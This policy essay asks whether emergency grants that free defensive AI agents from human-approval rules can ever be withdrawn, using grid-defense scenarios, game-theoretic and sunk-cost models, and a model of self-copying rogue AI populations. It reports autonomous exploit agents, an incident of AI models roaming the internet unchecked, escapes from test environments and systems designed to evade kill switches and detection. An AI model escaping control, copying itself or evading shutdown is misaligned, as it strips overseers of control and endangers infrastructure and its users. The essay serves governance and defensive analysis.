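# Whether defense against unrestricted AI is an emergency that ever ends

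## What it would mean for the emergency to end

Companies, utilities and governments that use AI to defend computer systems usually limit what it can do. The AI needs a person's approval before it does anything drastic, and it refuses some tasks, such as writing working attack code for a stranger. Attackers can run AI without these limits, which gives defenders a reason to loosen their rules temporarily during an attack. Whether they can tighten them again depends on whether the danger passes and on what happens to a defender who returns to the old rules while others do not.

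Suppose the company running a regional power grid uses an AI agent, a program that takes actions rather than only answering questions, to guard its control network. The agent is allowed to raise alarms and block a suspicious laptop on its own. It needs a human operator's approval to disconnect a substation's control systems, because a mistake could leave customers without power. One night an AI without limits starts breaking into substations faster than the operators can read the alarms. The head of operations suspends the approval rule, the agent disconnects everything it classes as compromised, and the intrusions stop before morning.

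The approval rule is still off, and it is unclear who should restore it and when. The shift supervisor can see that the alarms have stopped, but can't tell from a quiet network whether the attacker has given up, moved on to another utility, or paused until the slower humans are back in charge. The head of operations has the authority to restore the rule, and also the most to lose from restoring it a day too early.

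The rule existed for good reasons. *TwinGridShield* (2026), a design for checking a grid agent's commands before they take effect, starts from the premise that the agent's wrong answers can turn into actions on physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, advises limiting AI's active control of infrastructure without a human in the loop. In *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, the right degree of delegation depends on how much information the decision needs, how irreversible an error would be and how much time the human has to react. The attack in the scenario shortens the reaction time but leaves errors just as irreversible.

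The scenario is deliberately modest. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* estimates that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would mean a blackout of about a week for around 100 million people, roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any grid cyberattack on record.

Researchers have begun to work out who should decide when a defensive agent's emergency powers start and end. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts an idea from the regulation of driverless cars, in which the organization that deploys a cyber-defense agent writes down which actions it may take, on which systems and at which times. Signs of a severe ransomware attack, together with a recent integrity check, may temporarily let the agent isolate production machines that are normally off limits, and a human supervisor can suspend its authority. This extra permission depends on observable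 conditions rather than a date, so it ends when the warning signs clear. If they never clear, the conditions alone will not end it. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) has a simpler division, in which the agent may carry out rapid temporary containment but an operator must confirm any lasting change of policy, so the agent never decides whether the emergency is still going on.

American law offers a partial precedent in its rules for grid security emergencies. Once the President declares one, the Secretary of Energy may order protective measures (Department of Energy, 2018). Under the federal regulation *Internal Procedures for Issuance of a Grid Security Emergency Order* (eCFR, 2018), an order lapses after 15 days at most. The Secretary can reissue it only if the President finds in writing, each time, that the emergency continues or that the measures are still necessary. The Secretary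 may also rescind it early, and a utility under an order may petition to end it. Orders therefore end by default, and officials who want to extend one must justify doing so. But the regulation doesn't limit the number of renewals, and it covers orders to utilities rather than the authority of an AI agent.

### The terms

*Unrestricted AI* is AI that operates without the refusals, human approvals or other limits that a cautious developer would impose. It is a *rogue AI* if it acts outside the control of any person or organization, and an *adversary AI* if a hostile state, group or person directs it. The attacker in the grid scenario could be either. An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download, run and modify, so users can remove its developer's limits.

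An *emergency grant* is permission, given because of a crisis, for defensive AI to exceed its usual limits. A grant that stays in force between crises is a *standing grant*. *Rollback* here means withdrawing the grant and restoring the earlier limits, though engineers, including Kang and colleagues, also use the word for undoing a single action, such as reconnecting a quarantined server. *Re-grant time* is how long it takes to restore a withdrawn grant when a new crisis starts. This takes one phone call in a well-prepared utility and perhaps days in one where lawyers and insurers have to agree. The *rollback penalty* is the loss an actor suffers because it rolled back while rivals or attackers did not.

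An *episodic threat* comes in separate crises with recognizable ends, while a *persistent threat* continues without a break long enough to restore the old limits. *The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, revisits a 1978 case in which an American court drew a similar distinction. A utility had wanted federal regulators to respond to the Arab oil embargo by using Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, an older emergency power over the grid. The regulators declined, and the court sided with them because it saw dependence on foreign oil as a "continuing" emergency, whereas the statute was about "temporary" ones such as wartime disturbances. The same reasoning applies quite well to defense against unrestricted AI. If the threat is persistent, the honest response may be to write a new ordinary rule and defend it openly, because an emergency power is unsuited to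 a condition with no end in sight.

### Acting without approval, and doing what the AI normally refuses

The grid company's grant lets its agent *act without approval*. The limit belongs to the company, which can restore it by changing a setting.

A grant to *do normally refused tasks* usually relaxes a limit set by the AI's developer, which trains the model to refuse requests such as finding a way into a server and writing the code to get in. Defenders often need this work done on their own systems to learn which holes to close first, so a developer may relax the limit for defenders it has vetted. Rolling back the grant means closing their accounts, but they will still know about the flaws they found and have any attack code they saved.

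Either permission can exist without the other. A model might write attack code for a security team while a person reads every line before anything runs. The grid agent might disconnect substations without being asked but still refuse to write attack code.

The distinction matters because most of the evidence from 2026 is about refused or restricted tasks. For example, POWER magazine's *Project Glasswing* reported that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a coalition of 12 large technology companies the use of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix software flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic was giving access to a model the public could not use, not lifting a refusal, but in both cases a developer relaxes a restriction for chosen defenders and keeps it for everyone else. If developers keep such access open for years, that is weak evidence of whether a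 utility would, for just as long, let an agent disconnect substations without being asked.

### The argument for permanence

The case for expecting emergency grants to last runs in four steps.

1. The threat from unrestricted AI is persistent.
2. An actor that rolls back while attackers or rivals do not pays a rollback penalty.
3. Therefore no actor rolls back.
4. Therefore emergency grants that are temporary on paper become permanent in practice.

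*Persistence.* Events in late 2026 lend this step some support. In September, Google's threat analysts had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, according to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026). By mid-November they had found exploit_agent, a framework that compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security patch, looks for the flaw, drafts an attack and runs it without human involvement. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) also reports that Google counted 22 zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that have no fix yet) in August 2026, against an average of 8 a month in 2025. Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months of that November report, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous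 Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*.

These figures describe the whole internet, but a grant belongs to one defender. A particular utility may go months without a serious intrusion, even while attacks continue elsewhere. Many attacks can also be stopped without an emergency grant. Google's analysts found that the new frameworks mostly exploit known weaknesses and leave plenty of traces, so ordinary patching and monitoring will handle many of them. The step is true only if the attacks that *require* loosened limits keep coming, without lulls that are long compared with the re-grant time.

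Restricting AI again can put a defender at a disadvantage. *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (Khaama Press, 2026) quotes John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, as warning that defenders who rely on manual effort instead of AI agents risk falling behind. Google introduced an AI security product alongside the warning, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the mechanism is plausible. A utility that has restored human approval responds to the next attack at human speed. Even without an attack, an actor that restricts its AI loses ground if a competing company or hostile army keeps its own AI unrestricted and gets more out of it.

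The step is false where limits barely weaken the defense, for instance because the agent can take quick, reversible measures under the ordinary rules and a person has time to approve the rest. It is also false where an AI freed from those limits does more damage than the attacker would. Kang and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a defensive agent mistakes an approved bulk file transfer for ransomware and cuts off a service that customers are using. A utility that has had such an outage may consider the old rule a small burden.

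The step from penalty to refusal is the weakest in the argument as it stands. A penalty is a reason against rollback, but the limits also have benefits, so the inference holds only if the penalty outweighs them. Defenders already accept a handicap, because their developers restrict autonomy on purpose. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that every offensive AI system could execute at least some actions autonomously, compared with 85.7% of defensive systems, which mostly handled lower-risk tasks. This is evidence that people will bear some penalty for the sake of control. It is weaker evidence about rollback, since keeping a limit that nobody has lifted is easier than restoring one after an attack. The inference also assumes that each actor decides alone. A law or agreement that made all rivals restore their limits together would remove the part of the penalty that comes from rivals,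 but not the part that comes from attackers. A single actor that rolled back despite a real penalty would refute the step as worded, though how many would do so is the more interesting question.

A grant can shrink even if nobody fully rolls it back. The grid company might keep automatic disconnection for small substations and require approval again for large ones, or keep it everywhere and add a second person who can halt the agent immediately. The conclusion that grants are permanent in practice is false if they usually shrink in this way until little of the original exception remains, or if they expire and officials sometimes refuse to renew them.

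### Four ways a threat can end

"The danger has passed" can mean several things, and they call for different evidence.

The emergency could end with the attacker's elimination. For a criminal group, that means arrests and seized servers. For a rogue AI, it means finding every copy. For attackers in general, it also means preventing successors, which open-weight models make very hard. Some writers on advanced AI doubt that anything short of drastic measures would work. Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that even powerful, well-behaved AI systems could fail to hold off out-of-control ones, which left options such as forcibly stopping anyone from building them. Seth Herd similarly argued, in a comment on *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, that nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover is probably the only strategy that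 works in the long run. Both were discussing systems far beyond exploit_agent, and neither offers a measurement, but their arguments show how hard it would be to end the emergency by eliminating the attacker.

Attacks may instead become rare. Emergencies often end even when the threat is expected to return. In *Federal Power Act*, the Congressional Research Service covers the emergency orders that the Department of Energy has issued under Section 202(c). The shortest it found came during a Texas heat wave in September 2023 and lasted four hours on each of two days. The order could end even though there would be more heat waves, because the department could issue another one.

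A threat can also end while attacks continue, if targets become hard enough to withstand them. Once the grid company has repaired its controllers and divided its network so that a break-in at one substation cannot spread, human approval is fast enough. This ending is the easiest to verify, because a defender can hire people to attack its systems, but maintaining it is harder. Leo Simonovich, an executive at Siemens Energy, wrote in POWER magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that systems secure on Monday are vulnerable by Wednesday because new flaws appear on Tuesday, and that today's AI agents are the least capable that future infrastructure will face. If Simonovich is right, hardening has to be permanent work, but that does not by itself require limits to stay loosened.

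Finally, attackers who could still strike may decide against it for fear of the consequences. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory point out that deterrence needs an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh costs and change course. They doubt that sanctions, legal liability or even force would deter a rogue AI that can copy itself and secure its own computing power. States are a better prospect, provided that the victim can tell who attacked, which AI may also make harder. Defenders can hardly tell whether deterrence is working, because they see no attack whether an adversary has been deterred or is only waiting.

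### Danger that remains, and grants that nobody ends

A grant can outlast its crisis for two different reasons. The danger may remain, in which case the grant still serves its purpose. Or the danger may be over but nobody ends the grant, because no one has the duty to, because ending it is personally risky, or because someone has come to like having it.

The history of Section 202(c) has examples that lean each way. The longest set of orders that the Congressional Research Service identified let two coal-fired units in Virginia exceed mercury limits from June 2017 to March 2019, while a new transmission facility was built. The need lasted about as long as the construction, and then the orders stopped. In May 2025, a week before a Michigan coal plant was due to retire, the Department of Energy ordered it to stay open, and it later extended the order. *The President and the Power Grid* reports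 that state and federal regulators had already found the plant unnecessary, that the regional grid operator affirmed it had enough supply for the next year, and that the owner had lost $135 million on the arrangement by the end of 2025. The department maintained that the region faced a shortage. The dispute shows that the two causes are hard to separate from outside, because the official who wants to keep a power is often the one who certifies the danger.

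The remedies differ too. An expiry date helps when an emergency measure persists through neglect, but it does little when the danger remains. In that case, the choices are to harden the targets, reach an agreement with rivals or accept the new rule as ordinary policy. A measure kept through neglect can also become necessary over time. CISA and its partners warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills operators need when it fails. If the grid company leaves the approval rule off for three years, it may no longer employ anyone who could competently approve a disconnection at two in the morning. Restoring the rule would then carry a risk caused by the loss of skills, not by an attacker.

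Nine cases can test the argument because each challenges a particular step: a scenario of rogue AI that copies itself, three cybersecurity episodes from 2026, the AI companies' conditional safety commitments, and four older precedents from cyber doctrine, emergency law, air defense and nuclear forces. The four precedents are analogies. They are useful for understanding how institutions treat permissions under a lasting threat, but much less useful for understanding how an AI attacker behaves. Because the nine cases were not chosen at random, they can refute or support a step but cannot show how often it holds.

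## When withdrawing a permission pays: a worked model

An emergency grant should last only if the rollback penalty outweighs the benefit of restoring the limits. A small model helps show which factors decide that comparison. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real utility.

### One defender

Take the grid company again, a few weeks after the attack. Suppose it needs the grant in an average of λ crises a year, the re-grant time is τ days, and each day of delay in a crisis does d million dollars of damage. A company that has rolled back starts each of these crises under the old rules and stays under them for τ days, so it can expect to lose λ × τ × d million dollars a year.

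If the company keeps the grant, it avoids the delay, but the agent will sometimes disconnect a healthy substation by mistake or because an intruder tricks it. The expected yearly harm from these disconnections is h, which covers only the time between crises because the company would lift the limits during a crisis anyway. Keeping the grant is better when λτd is greater than h.

| Illustrative case | λ (crises a year) | τ (days) | d ($m a day) | Cost of delay, λτd ($m a year) | Harm from the grant, h ($m a year) | Cheaper choice |
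|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow re-grant | 0.5 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 8 | Keep the grant |
| Fast re-grant | 0.5 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 8 | Roll back |
| Fast re-grant, but rollback invites attacks | 1.5 | 1 | 10 | 15 | 8 | Keep the grant |

In the first case, a crisis comes every two years. Delay in restoring the permission would cause losses of 20 a year, compared with 8 from keeping it in place, so the company should keep it. In the second case, crises are just as frequent, but the company has settled the paperwork in advance and can restore the permission in a day. Losses from delay fall to 5 a year, so the company should withdraw the permission. The two options break even when restoring it takes 1.6 days.

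Re-grant time can therefore matter as much as the frequency of threats. The two multiply, so halving either one halves the loss from delay. The company can do little about the number of attackers, but it can shorten τ, and it can measure τ by running a drill. If restoring the grant takes only one phone call, though, people will sometimes make the call for a false alarm or for convenience, and each time some of the harm in h will return.

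The third case adds attackers who strike because they notice that the limits are back. If λ triples to 1.5, the damage from delay rises to 15 and the company should keep the grant. With a one-day re-grant, the same is true for any rate above 0.8 crises a year. At a rate of 1.5, rolling back would still be justified if the company cut its re-grant time to under about 13 hours. The formula also understates the harm from the extra attacks, because it counts only the damage from delay, and they would do some damage even if the company responded immediately.

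How likely this case is depends on whether attackers can tell that a company has restored its human approval rule. From outside, the rule is visible mainly as a slower response, so an intruder would have to probe to detect it. A company that restores the rule quietly may attract no additional attacks.

The company can also apply the rule to parts of the grant. Suppose that in the second case, automatic disconnection of large substations accounts for 6 of the yearly harm but 2 of the loss from delay, while small substations account for 2 of the harm and 3 of the loss from delay. The company should restore approval for the large ones and leave the small ones automatic. The total yearly loss would be 4, compared with 5 for a full rollback and 8 for keeping everything automatic.

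This analysis applies only if crises are separate. With 100 crises a year and a four-day re-grant, the formula would give 400 days of delay per year, which is impossible. Well before crises became that frequent, the company would be restoring the grant about as often as it withdrew it, and the threat would be persistent for practical purposes. For a rogue AI, λ would depend on how fast its copies spread and how fast defenders remove them.

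### Why a defender may keep waiting

The rule assumes that the company knows λ and can switch between the two regimes for free. In practice, re-granting the permission may take money as well as days, for instance for legal review and new safety tests, and nobody knows whether a lull will last.

*Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989) models a similar problem for a firm that pays one unrecoverable ("sunk") cost to enter a market and another to leave it, while the price of its product changes unpredictably. The firm needs two trigger prices. It enters only when the price exceeds its running costs plus the interest on the cost of entry, and it leaves only when the price falls below its running costs minus the interest on the cost of exit. Between the two triggers, it stays in or out of the market as before. A firm that entered when the price was high will therefore stay at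 prices too low to have made it enter. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found it to be significant even when sunk costs were small.

A much simpler example uses the grid company's numbers. In the fast re-grant case, rolling back saves 3 a year. Suppose that restoring the grant later would cost a one-off 12, and that λ has an even chance of jumping to 1.5 next year and staying there. Rolling back today then saves 3 this year but adds an expected cost of 6 for restoring the grant. Waiting is cheaper, because the company can still roll back next year if λ has not jumped. With these figures, it should wait whenever the chance of a jump is above 25%.

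If the jump does not come but the company fears it as much as before, the calculation gives the same answer a year later. The company could extend a temporary grant every year, with a decent reason each time, and never withdraw it. The grant can become permanent this way without constant attacks or a manager who enjoys the extra power, but only if restoring it is expensive. If restoring it cost 4 instead of 12, the expected cost would be 2 and the company should withdraw the grant at once.

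Evidence from firms fits this fairly well. *Sunk costs, uncertainty and market exit* (O'Brien and Folta, 2009) found that uncertainty discourages firms from leaving an industry only when the sunk costs of entering and leaving are large. It also cites a study of North American gold mines between 1988 and 1997, in which a model of this kind explained openings and closings better than a standard one. Another study it cites, of firms that stopped exporting, gave only mixed support. Closing a mine that may reopen is perhaps the closer parallel to withdrawing a grant.

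*Holding on for too long* (2010) reports an experiment in which most people kept a losing project even longer than this theory predicts, and entrepreneurs did much the same as everyone else. O'Brien and Folta argue, however, that such biases look small in the laboratory and may shrink when people are accountable for a decision and have time to make it. Accountability might have the opposite effect on the grid company's head of operations, who has the most to lose from rolling back too early. So an observer cannot tell from the delay alone whether a company that keeps its grant is being prudent or waiting too long.

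Uncertainty can also favor acting over waiting. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows mathematically that when changes in conditions tend to persist, well-entrenched firms become more likely to exit. A company with good reason to think a lull will last should likewise be more willing to roll back. Maoz (2008), in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, found that if a project takes long enough to build, some uncertainty can encourage investment instead of delaying it. A defender that needs a long time to restore a grant might similarly start doing so at the first hint of trouble, which would make an earlier rollback less risky than Dixit's model implies.

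### Two rivals

The attackers in the model so far have no interest in accepting limits together with the grid company, but rivals might accept limits together. Suppose two hostile states have both lifted the limits on the AI they use for cyber operations. Each must decide whether to restore them, and its payoff depends on what the other does. The illustrative payoffs below are for one state, and the other state's are symmetric.

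| | Rival restricts its AI | Rival stays unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict** | 3 | 0 |
| **Stay unrestricted** | 2 or 4 | 1 |

Both states prefer mutual limits (3 each) to no limits (1 each), and each does worst when it alone is limited. The open question is how much a state gains from being the only one without limits.

Suppose a state that stays unrestricted while its rival restricts gains 2. A state that expects its rival to restrict should then restrict too, since 3 is more than 2. A state that expects its rival to stay unrestricted should also stay unrestricted, since 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if nobody runs off after a rabbit. Mutual rollback is stable once each side trusts the other, but mutual refusal is also stable. If p is the probability that the rival restricts, restricting yields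 3p on average and staying unrestricted yields 2p + (1 − p), so a state should restrict when p is at least one half.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used the stag hunt to explain why states that would all prefer peace may still arm against each other. In a security dilemma, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis thought fear of being exploited (the payoff of 0 here) drives the dilemma most strongly. A state that can survive a surprise "need not match" its rival's arms in peacetime, because it can wait to mobilize.

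A short re-grant time gives a state the same kind of margin, which can make it safer to restore limits. If the state can lift its limits within hours of discovering that the rival has cheated, the payoff from restricting alone might be 0.75 instead of 0. It should then restrict if it sees at least a one-in-five chance that the rival will too, compared with one in two before.

Jervis also argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defense and others can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Permission for an agent to disconnect its own side's substations threatens nobody abroad, so a rival has little reason to respond to it. Permission to find flaws and write attack code is much harder for a rival to interpret, because the same code can test a state's own servers or break into someone else's. The game between rivals is therefore mostly about the second kind of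 permission.

Some of Jervis's remedies apply here too. Inspection can relieve immediate fears, and splitting one large concession into many small ones limits what either side loses if the other cheats. Two states could restore their limits one type of system at a time. One could also go first, as the United States did when it took its bombers off alert in 1991. But inspection is hard to combine with the quiet rollback that suits the grid company, because a state that hides its restored limits from attackers also hides them from the rival whose trust it needs.

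Jervis himself raised the main objection. A state that thinks hard about the security dilemma may treat an aggressor as if it were only frightened, as Britain did with Hitler. He also observed that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are.

### When cheating pays

Now suppose that being the only unrestricted side is worth 4. Each state then does better by staying unrestricted whatever its rival does: it gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival restricts, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival doesn't. Both states end up with 1, although both could have had 3 by restricting. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and if the states play it only once, trust does not help, because even a state that is certain its rival will restrict does better by staying unrestricted.

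This can change if the states choose again every round. Suppose each state restricts until the other cheats, then stays unrestricted forever. Let δ (delta) be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 that arrives one round later. It is lower for impatient governments and for those that doubt there will be a next round.

A state that always restricts receives 3 in every round. A state that cheats receives 4 now and 1 in every later round. Cheating therefore gains 1 immediately and loses 2 in each round after that. The future losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ and so on, which adds up to 2δ/(1 − δ). Restricting is at least as good as cheating when

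1 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ), which gives 1 − δ ≤ 2δ, and so δ ≥ 1/3.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) states the general result that the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain compliance among agents who repeatedly carry out a contract, provided their discount factor is above some threshold. The proof requires that every breach produce a public signal and that the injured party would really carry out the threat.

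The threshold of one third requires only that governments value the next round at least a third as much as the present one, but it assumes that the rival discovers the cheating after a single round. If discovery takes n rounds, the cheater collects its gain n times before any punishment begins, and the condition becomes δⁿ ≥ 1/3. With monthly rounds and a year to discovery, the monthly discount factor must be at least 0.91. If a year of undetected advantage is enough to win the contest for good, no later punishment will deter the cheater.

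*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a mutual pause in advanced AI development between a leading country and one six months behind. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a secret program could catch up. In an illustrative calibration, the time the lagging country would need to draw level falls from 12 months at the start to 5.74 months after two years. Once it drops below 6.89 months, in month 19, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the parties. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. Even while the agreement is sustainable, mutual racing remains an equilibrium. The paper models a pause in development, not a rollback of defensive permissions, but a promise to restore limits on AI would face the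 same difficulty if hidden violations became more useful over time.

Better monitoring has the opposite effect. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that verification makes agreements more stable because it stops a defector from building a large lead. If checks run almost in real time, a cheater would have to finish its decisive move quickly, perhaps within hours. Verification probably wouldn't work as well for a cyber-defense agent's permissions, because an approval rule is a software setting that an operator could switch off between inspections.

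Writers on AI disagree about which of the two games describes the AI arms race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. The paper measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a weighted share of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The formula has no term for harm from the country's own AI, though such harm might make winning the race unattractive. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is so dangerous even to its winner that it is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a trust dilemma. That danger lowers the 4 in the payoff table to 2.

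The second argument seems the stronger one for superintelligence, but it is weaker for the permissions at issue here. An unrestricted cyber agent can cause outages and leak attack code, but a government may well think it can tolerate that. In that case, being the only unrestricted side is probably better for it than mutual limits. Rollback between rivals would often be a prisoner's dilemma, and would depend on repeated interaction and quick detection of violations.

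Real people also play such games less calmly than the theory assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants in a race where an unsafe move advanced them 1.5 steps and a safe one only 1. Unsafe moves also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Neither raising the maximum from 60% to 90% nor participants' general taste for risk made a significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe move. In later exploratory analyses, participants were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. The experiment was much simpler than a national security decision, but the result suggests that a state that sees its rival pull ahead may lift its limits again even when patience would serve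 it better.

### Whether a limited AI can keep up

The model assumes that limits weaken a defender. *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*, a 2019 essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, gives a reason to think that well-resourced defenders could cope. The name comes from a proof that in certain games the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could adopt it. Christiano's assumption is that people with a similar share of the world's resources could use a strategy comparable to any that an AI with bad goals might use to gain lasting influence, and gain about as much. If people and AI systems loyal to them start with 99% of the resources, they should end with roughly 99% of the influence.

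If limits make every unit of the defenders' resources half as effective, their 99 units count as 49.5 against the attacker's 1, and their share falls only from 99% to 98%. A large coalition could easily accept such limits, but a single utility facing an attacker of equal strength could not, because its share would fall from a half to a third.

But the strategy-stealing assumption can also be an argument for keeping the permission. Defenders can copy an attacker's strategy only if their AI is allowed to carry it out. If the attacker's advantage comes from acting in seconds without approval, defenders whose AI must wait for approval can't copy it.

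There are other reasons to doubt that defenders could keep pace. Christiano offered the idea as an assumption to examine and listed ways it might fail. An AI that defers to its users will defer to them even when they are mistaken. A defensive AI also has to obey the law, while an attacker can steal money and take over other people's servers. Defenders do, however, have legal authority and public cooperation that the attacker lacks. Proportional shares also mean little if an attacker needs to succeed only once. An attacker that releases a sufficiently deadly pathogen has won even if it loses every contest over computer networks. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that investing in defense will be enough, since some technologies, including biological weapons, appear much easier to use than to defend against.

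### What the model leaves out

The most serious practical gap is that nobody knows λ. A company that has seen one crisis in two years would estimate it at 0.5 a year, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 2.8. That range includes rates at which the company should roll back and rates at which it should not. With a one-day re-grant, rolling back when λ is really 1.5 wastes 7 a year, while keeping the grant when λ is really 0.5 wastes only 3. If those are the only two possibilities, the company should roll back only when it is at least 70% sure that λ is 0.5.

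The model also assumes that the company bears all the losses. Suppose instead that it bears the whole cost of delay, 5 a year, but only half of the 8 in harm from the grant, while customers and neighboring utilities bear the rest. The company then compares 5 with 4 and keeps the grant, although rolling it back would reduce total losses. This is a reason to let a regulator decide, or to make the company pay for the outages its agent causes.

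A grant may also change who holds power, and a yearly sum like h measures that badly. The model assumes that the company can end the harm by withdrawing the permission. But a security agency that runs an unrestricted AI for several years may gain information, money and allies that help it resist withdrawal. Barnett and Scher count authoritarian power grabs and lock-in, where a harmful regime becomes permanent, among the catastrophic risks of advanced AI. If a standing grant had a 2% chance each year of becoming impossible to withdraw, the cumulative chance would be about a third after 20 years. A government that compared only each year's λτd with that year's h could renew the grant 20 times without counting that risk.

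## Rogue AI that copies itself: would an outbreak ever be over?

The frequency of crises is especially hard to guess when the attacker can multiply. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a company's test environment, copies itself to computers in several countries and begins breaking into business networks. Within days, cloud companies, utilities and governments lift the limits on their own AI so it can find the copies and shut down infected machines without waiting for approval. Three months later, nobody has seen a copy for weeks, and the defenders have to decide whether to restore the limits.

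So far, an outbreak of self-copying rogue AI is only a scenario. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) proposed ways to detect AI that has escaped human control, but could not test them on real incidents because nobody had confirmed one by that June. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) judged that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of loss of control, because AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person half an hour but struggled to recover from basic errors in longer work. Its assessment of long autonomous operation is now out of date. In the intrusion of July 2026, OpenAI's models roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). That is still far short of a population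 of copies that survives every attempt to remove it.

Some commentators expect a rogue AI to be a security incident that can be contained. Advisor Perspectives' *Rogue AI Is a Scary But Fixable Problem* (2026) recommends confidential reporting of serious incidents, outside audits of AI companies' security and clearer liability rules, and expects reasonable rules to keep AI agents under control. Others expect something more like an infestation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes copies that keep themselves running after their original task ends, while no organization has the authority to shut them down everywhere. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that AI companies are already building kill switches, but that researchers don't yet know whether people can stop a system designed to evade them.

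### How every outbreak can end while the threat remains

Both sides can be right because, as *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) points out, new escapes can sustain a population of rogue agents even while every existing line of copies is dying out.

Let b be the rate at which each copy makes new ones, and r the rate at which defenders remove each copy. Let i be the number of new rogue systems that appear each week from other sources, such as a fresh escape or a person who releases a modified open-weight model. If there are N copies, a week adds i + bN and removes rN. The number stops changing when these are equal, so

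i + bN = rN, which gives N = i/(r − b).

This holds only if r is greater than b. Otherwise the copies multiply until they run out of computers.

If b = 0.2, r = 0.5 and i = 3, an average copy survives two weeks and makes 0.4 further copies in that time, so every line dies out. A single escape leads to only 1.7 copies on average, including the first. Without new arrivals, an outbreak of 100 copies would shrink to one in about 15 weeks. With three arrivals a week, the number at large instead settles at about 3/0.3 = 10, even though defenders eventually eliminate every line.

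In reality the number of copies would fluctuate and sometimes reach zero by chance. If copying, removal and arrival happen at random at these average rates, there would be no copies for a total of about four hours a year. No defender would notice such a lull, let alone be able to use it to restore its limits. But if three new systems appeared each year instead of three each week, there would be no copies 86% of the time, and each period without copies would last four months on average. The threat would then be episodic. A company that could restore its grant in a day could compare λτd with the harm from keeping the grant, as it would for any other attacker.

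| What changes | i | b | r | Number of copies settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Half as many new systems | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Copying half as fast | 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| Removal half as fast | 3 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 60 |
| Removal slower than copying | 3 | 0.2 | 0.15 | No stable level |

A modest slowdown in removal does far more damage when r is already close to b. But the formula gives only the number of copies, not what each can do. Ten copies of a system that could design a pathogen would be an emergency even if their number were stable, while ten weak copies might be a nuisance comparable to the malware already on the internet.

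### What would change the three rates

The supply of new rogue systems, i, depends on how many organizations can build capable AI, how well they secure it and how many people deliberately release it. Audits and incident reporting should reduce accidental escapes from companies, but they do much less about open-weight models, because a developer cannot recall files that people have already downloaded. Barnett and Scher expect highly capable models to be openly released by default, and prefer an international halt to frontier AI development. A halt would reduce i at its source, but they think the research needed to resume safely could take decades. An old open-weight model may also become less dangerous as defenses improve, so even if rogue systems keep appearing, they may not remain a serious threat.

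The copying rate, b, depends on how much money and computing power a rogue system can obtain. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that organizations cap their agents' resources, spending and number. These caps help with an agent that an organization deployed carelessly, but nobody will apply them to one released on purpose. Better-secured computers lower b for every rogue system. Copies may also depend on each other. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) argues that collaboration between agents creates a population threshold for takeoff. If so, defenders might not need to find every copy, because a group below the threshold could die out on its own.

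Removal, r, starts with detection. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 experts and identified 12 kinds of observable trace. Network traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models is currently the most reliable place to look, since an agent that relies on those models has to contact them at every step of its reasoning. An agent that runs entirely on its own hardware leaves much less for outsiders to see, and Bollinger and colleagues warn that the opportunity for detection may be closing. Better open-weight models could therefore both raise i and lower r.

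### Drastic measures and their costs

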